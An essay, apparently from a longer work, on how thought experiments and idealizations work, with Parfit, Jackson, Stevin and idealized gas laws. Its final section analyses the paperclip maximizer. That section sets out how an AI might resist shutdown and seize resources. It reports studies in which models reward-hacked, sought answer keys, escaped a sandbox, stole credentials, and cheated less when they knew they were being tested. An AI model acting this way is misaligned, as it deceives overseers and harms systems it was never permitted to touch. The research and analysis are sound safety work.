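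Other philosophers accept the imagined surgery but dispute how Parfit counts people. David Lewis proposed that there were two people all along, who shared one body until the operation, as two roads can share a stretch of tarmac. Each survives in the ordinary way, so identity is never missing. This would block the argument at the fourth step, which assumes there was only one person before the operation. *Is What Matters Present in a Fission Scenario* (Muñoz-Corcuera, 2024) describes a more recent dispute. Eric Olson argued in 2019 that the argument fails on Parfit's own account of what kinds of things exist. Harold Noonan replied that it fails on any account, because the kind of division it requires is metaphysically impossible. If Noonan is right, Parfit can't dismiss the impossibility as merely technical. Gustafsson (2017) thinks Parfit's reasoning does not refute the view that what matters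 is being identical with someone who is alive later, but he offers a repaired version that does.

### Wilkes and the missing background

In a 1988 book, Kathleen Wilkes called philosophical thought experiments "both problematic and positively misleading", particularly cases like Parfit's. A good experimenter describes the conditions of an experiment, but Parfit tells us only that a man divides. We don't know whether people in his world divide every week, whether they can prevent it, or who inherits the marriage, the house and the prison sentence. Our idea of a person developed in a world where people don't divide, so nobody needed to answer these questions. Wilkes thought that if we met someone who split like an amoeba, we would not know what to say.

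According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wilkes doubted that adding detail could fix imagined cases about persons. Chemists can find out which details of an imagined case about gold are relevant, because gold is a natural kind with a nature they can discover. Wilkes held that persons are not a natural kind, and that there may be no answer, even in principle, about which details are relevant to them. She also argued that laws of nature are connected, so we can't imagine human beings splitting and assume that everything else about them stays the same.

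Meier (2022), in *Can thought experiments solve problems of personal identity?*, judges such cases by the standards of good experiments and also concludes that they fall short. Meier argues that some of them are "highly misleading" because they rest on false assumptions about human physiology.

According to the encyclopedia, Wilkes goes too far in requiring imagined cases to respect the laws of nature, because we can learn a lot by asking what would have happened after the Big Bang if gravity had weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square. That seems right, but we can answer the gravity question by changing a number in an equation. We have no equation for what else would change if people divided, so the example doesn't remove Wilkes's worry about background. In *Transplant Thought-Experiments*, Beck defends brain-transplant cases against Wilkes and Marya Schechtman, who both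 thought the cases lacked important detail. *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* reports a study that looked for inconsistencies suggesting bias in people's judgements about such cases and did not find them. This is somewhat reassuring, although people's judgements can be consistent and still wrong.

In *A Response*, Parfit (1987) agreed with part of a similar objection from the philosopher Grant Gillett, that a concept may not apply if we imagine away the facts it depends on. But he said that he was using the cases to study our beliefs, not our concepts. Suppose that surgeons replace half of someone's cells with exact copies. Most of us feel sure that the person who wakes up either is or isn't the original, even if nobody could find out which. Parfit thought this belief was false, and an impossible case can reveal that we hold it.

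The case can reveal what we believe, but it shows that dividing is as good as surviving only if our verdict is correct, so Wilkes's objection still matters. Parfit had another argument that identity is unimportant, which doesn't involve division. Suppose all of someone's brain cells have a fatal defect. Surgeons could replace the brain with healthy copies a hundredth at a time, over a hundred operations, or they could remove every part before putting in any of the copies. If a person lasts only as long as their brain does, the first method saves the patient and the second kills them, even though both leave the same cells in the same places. Parfit could not believe that the order of the steps mattered so much. Mark Johnston replied that small facts like these can matter because of the larger fact they add up to, in this case that somebody is still alive.

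### Gendler on exceptional cases

Gendler (2002), in *Personal identity and thought-experiments*, diagnoses the problem more precisely than Wilkes. She argues that our judgements are likely to be unreliable when a case separates features that merely happen to go together. In ordinary life, for example, being the same person goes along with having the same brain and remembering the same past. Nothing guarantees this, but we learned to think about people in a world where it is true.

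She nevertheless grants Parfit that someone about to divide might rationally care about both of the resulting people in the way we care about our own futures. But she denies that this makes identity unimportant, because an attitude can be reasonable even in a case that lacks the feature that normally justifies it.

The division case is roughly like a tied race. Runners get a gold medal for beating everyone else. If two tie for first place, neither has beaten everyone else, but it is reasonable to give them both gold. It doesn't follow that beating everyone else is unimportant in ordinary races. Parfit could answer that the tie shows the medal was always for running at least as fast as everyone else. Both descriptions fit the tie and every ordinary race, so we can't tell which is right by thinking harder about the tie. Parfit's argument about brain cells gives some reason to prefer his description,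 but the division case alone does not.

Gendler does not reject all exceptional cases. Her dissertation, *Imaginary Exceptions* (1996), argued that imaginary cases give us new knowledge by forcing us to make sense of exceptions. *Gendler on Why We Can't Trust Thought Experiments on Personal Identity* objects that she mishandles the main case she uses to illustrate the problem.

### Mary and the colour red

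In 1982 the Australian philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a brilliant scientist who has spent her life among black, white and grey things. From books and a black-and-white screen, she has learned everything that physics and neuroscience could ever say about colour vision. One day she sees a ripe tomato. Jackson aimed the case at physicalism, the view that everything is physical:

1. Before she sees the tomato, Mary knows every physical fact about colour vision.
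2. When she sees it, she learns what it is like to see red.
3. What she learns is a fact that she didn't know before.
4. So there is a fact about colour vision that is not physical.
5. So physicalism is false.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett disputed the claim that Mary learns something when she first sees colour. In his version, someone tries to trick Mary by showing her a bright blue banana as her first coloured object. She isn't fooled, because she knows that bananas are yellow and knows enough about how each colour would affect her to tell that this one is blue. Dennett thinks we find Jackson's version convincing because we picture someone who knows a great deal about colour, which is much easier than picturing someone who knows everything about it.

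Dennett's reply weakens Jackson's argument without refuting it. Mary might work out that the banana is blue by noticing her own reactions, and still be learning at that moment what blue looks like. But Jackson has to establish that she learns something, so Dennett can weaken the argument just by making us doubt that we can tell whether she does.

Other physicalists agree that Mary learns something but deny that it is a new fact. Lewis and Laurence Nemirow proposed that she gains abilities, such as imagining red and recognizing it at a glance. Others say she comes to know an old fact in a new way, like someone who knows that water puts out fires and then learns that H₂O does.

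Jackson changed his mind in the late 1990s. He had originally concluded that experiences have felt qualities, called qualia, which are not physical and have no effect on the physical world. But if qualia have no effects, they can't make Mary gasp at the tomato or leave her with a memory of red. Jackson came to think that her new knowledge must have a physical source, and that the intuition behind his argument was a mistake that needed explaining. He suggested that the intuition comes from misunderstanding what experience is. On his new view, seeing red is a way of representing the world, and Mary enters a kind of representational state that is new to her.

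The story remains useful to people who agree with the later Jackson. Anyone who thinks everything is physical has to say which step fails, and their answers have distinguished kinds of knowledge that are easy to confuse. The phrase "physical fact" is also ambiguous. It could mean a fact Mary could read in a science book or any fact about a physical thing. Jackson's conclusion requires that Mary know all the physical facts in the second sense, but her education guarantees only that she knows them in the first.

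### Intuition pumps

Dennett coined "intuition pump" in 1980 for a story designed to draw out a strong gut reaction. He thought philosophers often abuse such stories, "though seldom deliberately", but he used many of his own. His advice, which he credited to Douglas Hofstadter, was to treat the story as a machine with knobs and turn each one to see whether the verdict changes. *Thought Experiments Repositioned* (Levy, 2024) compares this to an ordinary experiment, in which we change one thing and watch what else changes.

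Some details of Mary's story can be changed without changing most people's verdict. She might see colours by pressing on her eyelids or looking at her own skin, but we can avoid this problem by supposing that she is colour-blind until a surgeon cures her. Changing what she studies is more revealing. Suppose that Mary knows every physical fact about cycling but has never been on a bicycle. She will probably fall off at first and learn something by practising, but nobody would conclude that cycling involves facts beyond physics. So even if Mary learns something from seeing the tomato, showing that physicalism is false takes a further argument.

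In Parfit's variation on his own case, a machine scans a traveller on Earth and builds an exact Replica on Mars, but damages the traveller's heart, so the traveller has only a few days to live. The Replica has all the traveller's memories and plans, and promises to finish the book the traveller was writing. Most people think the traveller's prospect is nearly as bad as ordinary death. Parfit thinks it is about as good as ordinary survival, though he admits this is hard to believe. The traveller's memories and character continue at least as well as they would after division. Readers who accept division but dread the traveller's prospect must be responding to something else, perhaps that in division each resulting person has half of the original brain, or that nobody is left behind to die.

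A philosophical zombie is physically identical to a conscious person and behaves in the same way, but has no experiences. In 1996 David Chalmers argued that we can conceive of zombies without contradiction, that they are therefore metaphysically possible, and that consciousness must then be something beyond the physical facts. The argument doesn't require zombies to be physically possible. One objection is that people can conceive of things that are metaphysically impossible. They could once conceive of water without hydrogen, for example, which is impossible if water is H₂O. Defenders of the zombie argument reply that those people were really imagining another liquid that looked like water. That explanation doesn't seem to work for pain, because anything that feels exactly like pain is pain.

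Frankish (2022) questions whether we have a clear enough idea of consciousness to begin with. Film zombies walk and eat but are supposedly dead, as if life were an essence that could drain out of a working body. We accept this poor theory of life for the sake of the film, and Frankish suspects that philosophical zombies rely on an equally poor theory of consciousness. If thought experiments are arguments, as Norton holds, then picturing a zombie vividly does not support the premise that one is possible, just as a shiny meter does not support the case for a perpetual motion machine.

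Paul Thagard, a Canadian philosopher and cognitive scientist, drew a more general conclusion in 2014. He accepted that thought experiments can suggest hypotheses and expose flaws in theories, but he considered them harmful when philosophers treat the resulting intuitions as evidence. He thought evidence should be repeatable and causally connected to the world, and that intuitions were poor on both counts. Dennett similarly complained that thought experiments rely on naive everyday concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with a thought experiment of Galileo's, in which people in a ship walk about, toss a ball and watch birds fly, but can't tell whether they are in port or sailing on a smooth sea. It uses only everyday concepts, yet the principle Galileo drew from it survives in Einstein's relativity. But Galileo's case, unlike an impossible one, could be tested on a real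 ship.

The philosopher Timothy Williamson offers a defence that doesn't depend on such a test. He thinks we should stop talking about intuition as if it were a special faculty. When we judge that Smith doesn't know who will get the job, we use the same ability we use every day to judge whether our neighbours know what they are talking about. This is a good defence of Gettier's case, because the case could happen in an ordinary office. It gives less support to Parfit's, because nobody has practice in judging people who divide.

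## When a false assumption still gives understanding

Parfit's division may be impossible, but ordinary science also relies on impossible assumptions. Physics students learn to assume that gas molecules take up no room and never attract one another. From this they get the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, where P is pressure, V is volume, n is the amount of gas, T is temperature and R is a constant. No real gas fits this description, but the law works well for many gases. Philosophers of science have proposed several explanations of how a false assumption can help in this way, and most also apply to thought experiments.

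### Why scientists keep false assumptions

In 1985 Ernan McMullin gave a cautious explanation. Scientists simplify because the full problem is too hard, and they justify the simplification by gradually putting the complications back. The van der Waals equation does this for gases:

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

Here a represents the attraction between molecules and b the room they take up. If both are zero, the equation reduces to the ideal gas law. For carbon dioxide at room temperature and ordinary pressure, PV is only about half a percent below nRT, but at fifty times that pressure it is about a third below. We can therefore use the size of the corrections to judge when we can ignore them. John Earman stated a related rule in 2004, that an effect isn't real if it disappears when we remove the idealizations.

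Michael Strevens thinks that some idealizations also carry information. Setting the forces between molecules to zero vividly shows that they make no difference to how a thin gas behaves. Economists do something similar when they treat car buyers as perfectly rational. Individual buyers aren't, but if their quirks cancel out, the assumption can still help explain total sales. It wouldn't help a psychologist explain why teenage boys like flashy cars.

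Potochnik points out in *Abandoning Veritism* that scientists often keep an idealization after they have something more accurate, although McMullin's explanation might suggest that they should drop it. For example, biologists use game theory to explain cooperation, assuming that a strategy spreads in proportion to its success, even though they know that real inheritance is more complicated. Adding the genetics would describe one species more accurately but hide a pattern that it shares with other species, and even with governments. Potochnik thinks such idealizations can be permanent because they give scientists the understanding they want.

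Catherine Elgin calls false assumptions that still give understanding "felicitous falsehoods". *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* (Elgin, 2022) compares a model to a paint sample, which shows the colour a wall will have but not its size. Elgin calls this exemplification, which means having a feature and drawing attention to it. Biologists, for example, imagine an infinite population, where chance has no noticeable effect, so that the effects of natural selection stand out. Maxwell pictured the electromagnetic field as full of spinning vortices separated by little wheels, and this picture shares a structure with the field even though the wheels don't exist.

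People can misread such a model. Textbook drawings usually stretch the Earth's orbit to show that it is an ellipse, although it is almost a circle. A student who takes the shape literally might conclude that summer comes when the Earth is closest to the Sun. Elgin accepts that models need interpretation, but disagrees with Potochnik about why we need them. Potochnik emphasizes the limits of human minds, whereas Elgin thinks a good model is more like a telescope than like glasses that correct poor eyesight.

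### Must an explanation be true?

Carl Hempel and many later philosophers have required the statements in an explanation to be true, or at least approximately true. On this view, a leak that never happened can't explain a damp wall, however well a leak would account for the damp. Likewise, the false assumption that gas molecules never attract one another can't explain how a real gas behaves.

Strevens interprets "the molecules don't attract one another" as the true claim that their attraction makes no difference here. Christopher Pincock and Insa Lawler think the falsehood helps us reach or grasp a true explanation without being part of it. Potochnik drops the requirement that every assumption be true, but still requires the explanation as a whole to be accurate enough.

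Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, argue that the false part of an idealization is only a convenience. Their main example is a more accurate equation for a gas:

PV/NkT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + D/V³ + …

N is the number of molecules and k is Boltzmann's constant. The term with B corrects for interactions between pairs of molecules, the term with C for interactions among three, and so on. In a thin gas V is large, so the corrections almost vanish. Someone who works through this equation learns that the interactions hardly matter, without assuming that there are none.

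Elgin replies that the longer equation can give too much information, since a reader may wonder why it includes terms that make no difference. But this shows only that the short equation is easier to learn from, which Sullivan and Khalifa accept. The two sides still disagree about whether making something easier to grasp contributes to understanding or is only a convenience. We can judge a particular falsehood without settling that, because both sides agree that the model must match the facts in the relevant respect.

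### Partial checks on an idealization

Often nobody can do the more accurate calculation. Tarja Knuuttila and Mary Morgan object that philosophers write as if scientists began with a complete description of the world, simplified it and could reverse the steps. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, agree that nobody has a complete description to return to. But they argue that scientists can still check an idealized model against something more realistic, even if that is idealized too, and they describe three ways to do this.

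The most rigorous way to check a false assumption is to vary a number within one family of models, such as a or b in the van der Waals equation. This is impossible if the false assumptions depend on each other too much to change one at a time, or if the result jumps as the number approaches its idealized value.

Scientists can also look for the same feature in a different kind of model. The earliest models of black holes assumed perfect symmetry, and they contained singularities, where the theory breaks down. Physicists long suspected that the symmetry had produced them. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking then proved that singularities occur under much more general conditions. Their theorems assumed a "trapped surface", a closed surface from which even outward-going light gets pulled together, and nobody knew whether one could form. In 2009 Demetrios Christodoulou showed that general relativity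 allows trapped surfaces to form without special symmetry. Each step removed a doubtful assumption, though none of the models fully described a real black hole.

The remaining check is to compare a series of improved models with measurements. Newton's theory at first seemed to predict that the Moon's orbit would turn only about half as fast as astronomers observed. Alexis Clairaut carried the calculation further and his result matched the observations, which supported both the theory and the improved calculation. Bohr's 1913 model of the atom predicted to three figures a constant governing the colours of light from hydrogen, and a relativistic version explained finer details. But other discrepancies persisted through later revisions, and physicists abandoned the model.

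A good early match between a model's predictions and measurements is therefore weak evidence for the model. One of Luo and Chua's own examples, the Ising model, represents a material as a grid in which each point has one of two states. In the 1960s physicists used it to predict a number describing how gases behave near the point where gas and liquid become indistinguishable. The model gave about 5.2, older theories gave 3, and measurements suggested about 4.2, so the Ising model was only slightly closer. Later refinements and measurements brought the predicted and measured values closer together, which is a better reason to trust the model.

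### Explaining how something could happen

A detective shows that a thief could have entered a locked gallery through the skylight. This how-possibly explanation refutes a guard who says that nobody could have got in. To explain what did happen, the detective needs evidence that the thief used the skylight rather than, say, a stolen key. Predicting that the next thief will come through the skylight requires different evidence, such as how often burglars choose that route.

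In *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016) apply the distinction to toy models, which are extremely simple and highly idealized. Some are embedded in a well-confirmed theory. For example, a model of the Sun and a single planet leaves out all the other planets, but we can use Newtonian mechanics to add them and estimate how much they matter. Such a model can explain why a real planet's orbit is nearly an ellipse.

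Other toy models stand alone. In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling modelled racial segregation by placing agents of two colours at random on a grid. In one version, an agent moves to a nearby empty spot if fewer than about 30% of its neighbours share its colour, so an agent with eight neighbours stays where it is if at least three match it. After a few rounds, the grid separates into blocks of one colour, even if the agents would prefer mixed areas.

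Schelling's model challenges the idea that segregation must result from strong racist preferences. It doesn't explain why Chicago is segregated, because Chicago's residents never started out randomly mixed and the model leaves out income and education. Strevens's defence doesn't obviously help, because nobody has shown that those factors make no difference. Reutlinger and colleagues conclude that the model gives only how-possibly understanding. They say the same of some other stand-alone models, but not all.

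Their other main example is a model of incomes in which two people chosen at random pool their money and split it at random. After many exchanges, the model reproduces the general shape of income distributions in many real economies. Hardly anyone earns a living this way, and a different process could produce the same shape. But the model led to one that fits the data more closely, in which people keep some savings out of each exchange. A how-possibly explanation can therefore be a useful starting point even if its mechanism is wrong.

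*Is credibility a guide to possibility?* raises a challenge for stand-alone models, which lack the support that embedded models get from a well-confirmed theory. A stand-alone model's mechanism may be believable but impossible. *Self-oscillation* (2011) describes a famous example, the overbalanced wheel, a perpetual motion machine that inventors have proposed since at least the twelfth century. It seems believable because its weights shift as it turns, so that one side always seems heavier. It can't work because a machine driven only by gravity has to keep lowering its centre of mass to overcome friction, and the wheel's centre of mass is back at its original height after each full turn. We have better reason to believe Schelling's case, since we know that people can have mild preferences about their neighbours and can move house.

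### Four questions for Stevin's chain

These accounts suggest four questions to ask about any thought experiment that contains a falsehood:

1. What is the target claim?
2. Which false details does the inference use?
3. Does the claim survive when we change those details?
4. Is there independent support for the step from the case to the world?

Stevin's chain is a good test case because we know its conclusion is right and its equipment is impossible. Linda Hall Library's *Simon Stevin* describes a loop of 14 equal spheres draped over a prism. Four lie on the long side, two on the short side, which is half as long, and eight hang below. If the loop slid until each sphere reached the next one's place, the arrangement would be the same as before, so the loop would keep sliding forever. Stevin thought this absurd. He concluded that the loop stays still and that, without the eight hanging spheres,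 the four on the long side balance the two on the short side.

**The target claim.** Weights on two slopes of equal height balance when they are in the same ratio as the lengths of the slopes. In a corollary, which *Inclined plane* gives in English, Stevin makes the short side vertical. A weight on a slope then balances a hanging weight half as heavy if the slope is twice as long as it is high. In general, holding a weight W on a slope of length L and height h takes a pull of

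F = W × h/L

This claim is about things at rest. *Motion and Proportion in Simon Stevin's Mechanics* (Van Dyck, 2017) explains that Stevin thought impediments such as friction were inseparable from motion, so he treated instruments at rest differently from moving ones.

Any number of spheres would work, and so would a uniform rope. The assumption that there is no friction matters more, because friction could hold the loop still whether or not the weights balanced. Leaving friction out is also the kind of concession Popper wanted, since it makes it easier for the loop to move.

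Ignoring friction also creates a problem, because a frictionless loop would keep sliding forever if somebody pushed it, and that isn't absurd. *Self-oscillation* distinguishes motion that merely never stops from a machine that does useful work, such as lifting a weight. Stevin only needs to rule out the machine. A loop that started from rest because one side pulled harder would gain speed on every circuit and could drive a mill without any source of energy. The nineteenth-century historian William Whewell suggested that Stevin could have defended his premise by arguing that weight moves a thing towards some position and has no tendency to move it further. The loop has no such position to reach, because it always looks the same.

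**Changing the details.** Suppose a block weighing 100 newtons sits on a slope twice as long as it is high. Without friction, holding it takes a pull of exactly 50 newtons. If friction can supply up to a tenth of the force pressing the block against the slope, any pull between about 41 and 59 newtons will hold it. As we reduce the friction, this range narrows toward 50. Stevin's law still gives the middle of the range. With enough friction, the block needs no pull at all.

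The argument also works without the loop. *Newton's Second Law* (2026) considers two identical bodies joined over a prism with one steep side and one shallow side. If the pull were weaker on the steep side, the body there would rise by itself, and it would rise further than the other body fell. That would create energy from nothing, so the pull can't be weaker there. Comparing heights also gives Stevin's exact ratio. If the six spheres move a short distance along the slopes, the two on the short side change height twice as much as the four on the long side, in the opposite direction. These changes cancel, so the movement releases no energy.

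**Independent support.** Centuries of failed attempts to build perpetual motion machines support Stevin's main premise, and physicists later explained these failures by the conservation of energy. Anyone can also test the conclusion directly with a smooth ramp, a cart and a spring balance. The chain therefore passes this test, provided that the premise rules out only free work, not endless motion, and that we correct the law for friction on rough ramps.

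Szilard's engine does much worse on the third question, because its conclusion about measurement depends on equipment that doesn't jitter.

How robust a result must be also depends on the claim it is meant to support. Showing that something can happen takes only one version of the case in which every essential detail is realistic and the outcome still follows. A forecast that it will probably happen requires the outcome to follow in most of the circumstances we are likely to meet. Schelling's model could therefore show that mild preferences can produce segregation but still be a poor basis for predicting what will happen in a particular city.

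### When a falsehood is not useful

Sullivan and Khalifa have a good answer to the defence that a bad thought experiment was useful because it made people think. They imagine people who can't see that Einstein's IQ is irrelevant to the behaviour of a gas until someone tells them that gas particles are a community of thinking beings who have banished Einstein. The story leads these people to a true belief, but it would be odd to credit it with explaining anything about gases. It also fails the third question, because if the particles had welcomed Einstein instead, the same reasoning would suggest that his IQ did matter.

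A useful thought experiment must therefore do more than be memorable or lead someone to a true belief. Sullivan and Khalifa note that ignorance and bias can produce ideas as striking as those of careful research, and that making a false idea more striking can make it more harmful. If the target claim depends on the falsehood, a vivid story only makes the mistake harder to correct.

A thought experiment can also fail when its target claim is true. Elgin judges a model by whether it helps people draw informative conclusions and keeps them from drawing misleading ones. Heisenberg's microscope helps readers draw informative conclusions about the limits of measurement, but it also encourages them to think that electrons always have exact positions and momenta. Teachers can prevent this with a warning. The falsehood isn't worth keeping if readers still make the mistake despite the warning and a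 more accurate explanation would have taught them the same thing with no more effort.

We can test whether a story gives understanding by asking people about cases it didn't cover. Someone who has understood Stevin's chain should be able to say that holding a load on a slope three times as long as it is high takes a pull of a third of the load's weight. They should also expect a rough ramp to behave differently. If people who have heard the story do no better on such questions than people who haven't, the story wasn't useful, even if they enjoyed it.

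## The paperclip maximizer and other simplified AI stories

In the paperclip maximizer thought experiment, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips is so capable that it turns the whole Earth, including people, into paperclips and the factories that make them. We can't test this scenario the way we can test Stevin's law on a ramp.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, used the image in a March 2003 message to a mailing list about future technology. The text survives in a discussion on LessWrong, a forum he later founded. He described the kind of hostile AI that worried him as a "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He added that this goal seems stupid to us only because we judge it with our full set of moral values.

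The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom published a version in the same year, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003). He discussed superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He thought such a mind might willingly serve humanity or might have a "sole goal" that was "completely arbitrary", such as making paperclips. In his example, a well-meaning team of programmers makes "a big mistake" in designing the goal system. It is unclear who had the idea first. Alignment Forum's *Paperclip maximizer*, an encyclopedia entry on a site for AI safety research, once credited the idea to conversations between the two men and later to Yudkowsky's message, according to its edit history.

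### From paperclips to catastrophe

Written out in steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A very capable AI has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible.
2. Its intelligence does not make it care about anything else.
3. Matter, energy and computing power would help it make more paperclips. If people switched it off or changed its goal, it would make fewer.
4. So it gathers resources, resists being switched off and protects its goal.
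5. People need the same resources and try to stop it.
6. It is more powerful than they are, so it wins.
7. So an AI can be catastrophic even if its goal is harmless in itself.

The second step relies on what *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) calls the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. The main reason to believe it is that knowing how to bring something about is different from wanting it. If a programmer reverses the scoring in a chess program, the program will use the same skill to look for ways to lose. One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent mind might discover moral truths and act on them. But people who disagree about much else accept part of the thesis. In answering a list of Yudkowsky's claims, the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice". The thesis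 is only that a brilliant paperclip maker is possible, which leaves open whether any actual method of building AI would produce one.

The next two steps rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that many different goals give an AI the same reasons to acquire resources and stay switched on. An AI would also have a reason to keep its goal. Someone who wants X above all will not willingly become someone who wants Y, because then X would be less likely to happen. Bostrom originally used this point to reassure people that a superintelligence that started out friendly would stay friendly. He limited it to minds with "a clearly identified top goal" and remarked that human beings may not have one. Today's AI systems may not have one either, since their developers train them rather than writing a goal into them directly.

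### How the AI came to want paperclips

The story leaves out where the AI's goal came from, and people have filled the gap in three ways. In the foolish-order reading, a factory owner tells an AI to make as many paperclips as it can, and it obeys. In the loophole reading, the developers choose a sensible target, but the AI meets it in a way they didn't want. For example, an AI with the goal of increasing the number of smiles might reshape people's faces or fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. In the stray-goal reading, the developers train the AI to do something useful, but it ends up with a goal nobody chose.

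AIs already learn unintended goals on a small scale. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of an AI that earned points in a video game for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the AI learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin.

The readings call for different remedies. A wiser owner could avoid giving the foolish order, and more careful developers might close the loophole. Neither would help if the AI adopted a stray goal instead of the one its developers were trying to give it. AI safety researchers call a badly chosen goal "outer misalignment" and a failure to adopt the chosen goal "inner misalignment".

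In October 2022 Yudkowsky complained on Twitter that people had taken the paperclip story to be about an AI following a foolish order, when he had meant it to be about an AI with a goal nobody intended. He considered the lesson they drew false. The Alignment Forum's encyclopedia entry is now titled *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*. In the new version, the AI fills the universe with tiny molecular squiggles that happen to be shaped like paperclips. Nobody would order molecular squiggles, so readers are less likely to picture a factory owner giving instructions.

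Yudkowsky's complaint about the lesson is fair, but the early texts don't clearly support his reading, and readers had good reason to imagine a foolish order. His 2003 message describes the AI's goal but not how the AI acquired it. Bostrom's "big mistake" sounds more like a design error than an accident of training. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2017) quotes Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI that manages a factory "is given the final goal" of maximizing paperclips.

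The new name, "squiggle maximizer", caused its own confusion. One commenter on LessWrong wrote that the paperclip story is a good way to introduce beginners to the subject, although nobody believes it is exactly what will happen. The squiggle maximizer seemed to the commenter to be a theory about what a superintelligence would really do, and they had seen no argument that squiggles were more likely than paperclips or anything else. If the squiggle maximizer is meant as a forecast, it is reasonable to ask for evidence, which the paperclip story didn't need because it was only an illustration.

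### Would anyone build one?

The common objection that no company would build a superintelligence to make paperclips is a good reply to the reading in which someone foolishly orders an AI to make them. According to the Alignment Forum entry, paperclips made a suitable example partly because nobody was likely to build such a system. But an AI could also end up with a stray goal that nobody meant to give it.

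OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case. After the company released its GPT-5.1 model, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers. The company traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced only 2.5% of answers but two-thirds of the uses of "goblin". During training, a scoring signal meant to encourage playful language had unintentionally given higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures.

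As the model mentioned goblins more under the Nerdy personality, it also mentioned them more without it, by nearly the same proportion, even though the reward signal applied only to the Nerdy answers. The habit therefore started as a loophole in the scoring and turned into something closer to a stray goal, so both readings can fit one case. It was still only a habit of speech, and there is no sign that the model would have taken other actions to promote goblins.

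### What trained models pursue

Another objection is that language models are not trained to maximize a single quantity. Yudkowsky has answered that the number of goals doesn't matter, because an AI trying to make both paperclips and staples would use up the world just as thoroughly as one trying to make only paperclips. He is right about those two goals, but his answer would be wrong if one of the AI's goals were to let people stay in control and it gave that goal enough weight, so what the goals are matters more than how many there are.

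The objection also leaves out a later stage of training. Language models first learn to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a grader, usually another program, scores the results. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that this scoring reduces complicated human values to simple scores or pass/fail grades. Models often learn to get good scores in ways their developers didn't intend, which researchers call reward hacking.

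Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and the research organization Apollo Research, tested whether this kind of training makes a model care about the grader itself. They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents about how graders mark computer code. One copy learned that the grader prefers style A while OpenAI's leaders prefer style B. The other copy learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and calculated

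grader gap = (how often the first copy uses A) − (how often the second copy uses A)

If both copies follow the grader, the first uses A and the second uses B, and the gap is large and positive. If both follow OpenAI's leaders, the gap is negative. If neither copy follows either one, it is near zero. The team also ran versions in which the grader disagreed with the user. They measured the gap at several points during the training of an OpenAI model that had not yet had any safety training, and the gap tended to grow. The gaps stayed comparatively small when the test pitted the other authorities against each other. In a separate example, a model had to produce a random odd number, but it answered 4 after a stray note in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers.

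A useful check on the method is that the gap on one coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit its scoring. But a model that follows the grader might value high scores for their own sake or as a means to something else, and Højmark and colleagues don't try to distinguish the two.

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trained a large model on 80 sets of tasks that they knew it could cheat on. In simulated tests afterwards, the model broke out of its closed computing environment, stole credentials and attacked other organizations' systems to get an answer key. The version from before this training never made unauthorized attacks. This is good evidence for part of instrumental convergence, because a harmless goal (a high score) led the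 model to seize access it had no right to.

The same experiment counts against other parts of the story. The team found no evidence that the model tried to preserve itself or pursued a high score beyond the task at hand. In tests without an obvious grader, it appeared to be aligned. A paperclip maximizer never finishes its task, but this model's goal seems to have been only to do well on the current one. That would make it less dangerous than the AI in the story, although it might still do a lot of damage during a single long task.

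Models trained in ordinary ways also try to cheat. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave leading models programming problems in an environment that contained no copy of the answer. Nearly every model searched for one anyway, mostly on the hardest problems, for example by looking through the project's history for the published fix. Gui thinks they learned to do this from training tasks where the answer was available.

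The newest models seem to cheat less. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that found the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models far less likely to cheat. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on a set of tests designed to tempt models into cheating, compared with about 30% for the next most honest model. On one test, however, its rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt mentioned that the test measured the behaviour of AI agents, while the rate for the older Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. These are tentative results from a couple of days' work, but they suggest that low rates of cheating in tests may overstate the improvement. Anthropic has acknowledged that its pre-release checks missed severe misalignment, and says it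 is removing training tasks that reward bad behaviour.

### Would the AI have a control problem too?

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, accepts much of the paperclip story and asks whether the AI would choose to take over. In his model, anyone can take everything from anyone less powerful. Let s stand for a person's power, from 0 for the weakest person to 1 for the strongest, and let f(s) be the resources that person holds. Reaching power y costs the AI c(y). It then has

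∫₀^y f(s) ds − c(y)

left to turn into paperclips. It will go all the way to y = 1 if each increase in power always brings in more than it costs. Suppose that everyone holds the same amount and the total is 1. If c(y) = y²/4, the AI takes everything and has three-quarters left after paying for its power. If c(y) = y², it does best by stopping at y = 1/2, and the stronger half of humanity keeps its resources. The usual story never mentions the cost of power, but the outcome depends on it.

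Gans then assumes that AIs can improve themselves only by switching on other, specialized AIs. To gain power, the paperclip AI would need a helper that specializes in gaining power. But the helper would have a different goal and would soon be stronger than the paperclip AI, so it could take the paperclip AI's resources as well as ours. The paperclip AI would face the same problem with its helper that we face with superintelligence, so it would switch on helpers that do research, but never one that seeks power.

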